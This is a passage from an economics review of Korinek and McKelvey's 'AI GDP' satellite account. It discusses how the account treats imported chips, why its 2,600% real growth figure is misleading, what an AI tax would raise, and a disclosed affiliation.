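The 2025 estimate equals about 0.8% of American GDP, but this isn't AI's share of the economy. The island imports its chips, which raise its investment and its imports equally and so add nothing to its GDP. AI GDP therefore leaves out chip design and data centre construction, which the official accounts include. It also leaves out the pay of AI companies' engineers, who are treated as living on the mainland, while BEA counts pay as part of a company's value added.

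Conversely, AI GDP includes services that the official accounts leave out. The table shows the difference for the rack that costs about $4.4 million without its land. The figures are based on the multipliers above and the assumption that the rack earns $4.7 million a year in rent and uses $105,000 of electricity.

| What happens | Change in measured US GDP | AI GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A company installs the rack, with imported equipment | +$1.1 million | $0 |
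| A developer uses it for a year to train models | +$4.7 million | $4.6 million |
| An AI company uses it for a year to serve American insurers, which produce no more than before | $0 | $6.5 million |
| An AI company uses it for a year to run a free chatbot | $0 | $6.5 million |

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth mostly cover activity in the first row, which AI GDP excludes. Adding or comparing the two figures would mix different activities.

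Korinek and McKelvey see the last row as an advantage and a practical reason to build a satellite account from computing instead of revenue. Such an account would depart from the main accounts' definitions, which BEA's satellite accounts normally follow.

### Real growth of 2,600% a year

Korinek and McKelvey find that quality-adjusted AI GDP grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025. Almost all the difference from the 145% growth in dollars comes from their price indexes, especially the 94% annual fall in the price of AI services.

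At that growth rate, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the whole American economy. This overstates the value customers received, because it is what the services of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, and customers would have bought far fewer at those prices.

Valuing 2023 at 2025 prices gives an equally odd result. The island's output in 2023 would be worth about $1.5 billion, and the electricity and labour it imported would be worth about $4.2 billion if their prices had not changed, so its GDP would be negative. Korinek and McKelvey avoid this result by comparing each year with the next and linking the changes, as the BEA does. The method is sensible, but it cannot make the long-run totals meaningful when prices fall so fast.

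Their upper bound of 2 and 4 extra percentage points of American growth in 2024 and 2025 warrants the same caution. It is roughly what BEA's formula would give if every AI service went to a final buyer. Most buyers are probably businesses, so growth would reach that bound only if those businesses' output rose as fast as the quality of the AI they use.

An insurer that spent $100 on AI services in 2024 and increased its spending at the average rate would have spent $242 in 2025 and, according to the price index, received 39 times as much service. To pass on the whole gain, it would have had to sell about $3,750 more insurance at 2024 prices. No increase like that occurred. Carollo and colleagues find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity growth has been small so far.

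Korinek and McKelvey accept much of this, and say that AI GDP should complement official GDP, not replace it. They argue that growth would still be extraordinary even if they had overstated the improvement in quality. They also think that if AI came to replace workers, the growth that GDP now misses could appear in it quite suddenly.

*Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of their paper, reaches a similar compromise. It recommends treating the growth rates as a sign of what AI could produce rather than as growth in GDP or welfare, and publishing AI satellite accounts with a range for each uncertain assumption. The 3-by-3 table above is a simple version of such a range.

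Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company whose services are among those the framework measures. The paper discloses this and says he did the work as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and a professor at the University of Virginia. Others can see and change the assumptions, which is a better safeguard than the disclosure.

In the policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge statistical agencies to begin AI satellite accounts now. Governments took decades to start counting research as investment after the change was proposed. Taxation is one reason for urgency. Income and payroll taxes depend on wages, so if AI replaced many workers, governments might want to tax AI instead. They cannot currently use official statistics to estimate how much such a tax would raise.

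AI GDP is more useful than the existing accounts for estimating what a tax on AI would raise, although only the dollar figures matter for this, not the 2,600%. A 10% tax on the $219 billion of computing behind the 2025 estimate would raise about $22 billion if companies changed nothing in response. A 10% tax on sales of AI services would raise less than $16 billion, which is 10% of the $164 billion estimate, because that estimate includes free use, which a sales tax wouldn't cover.
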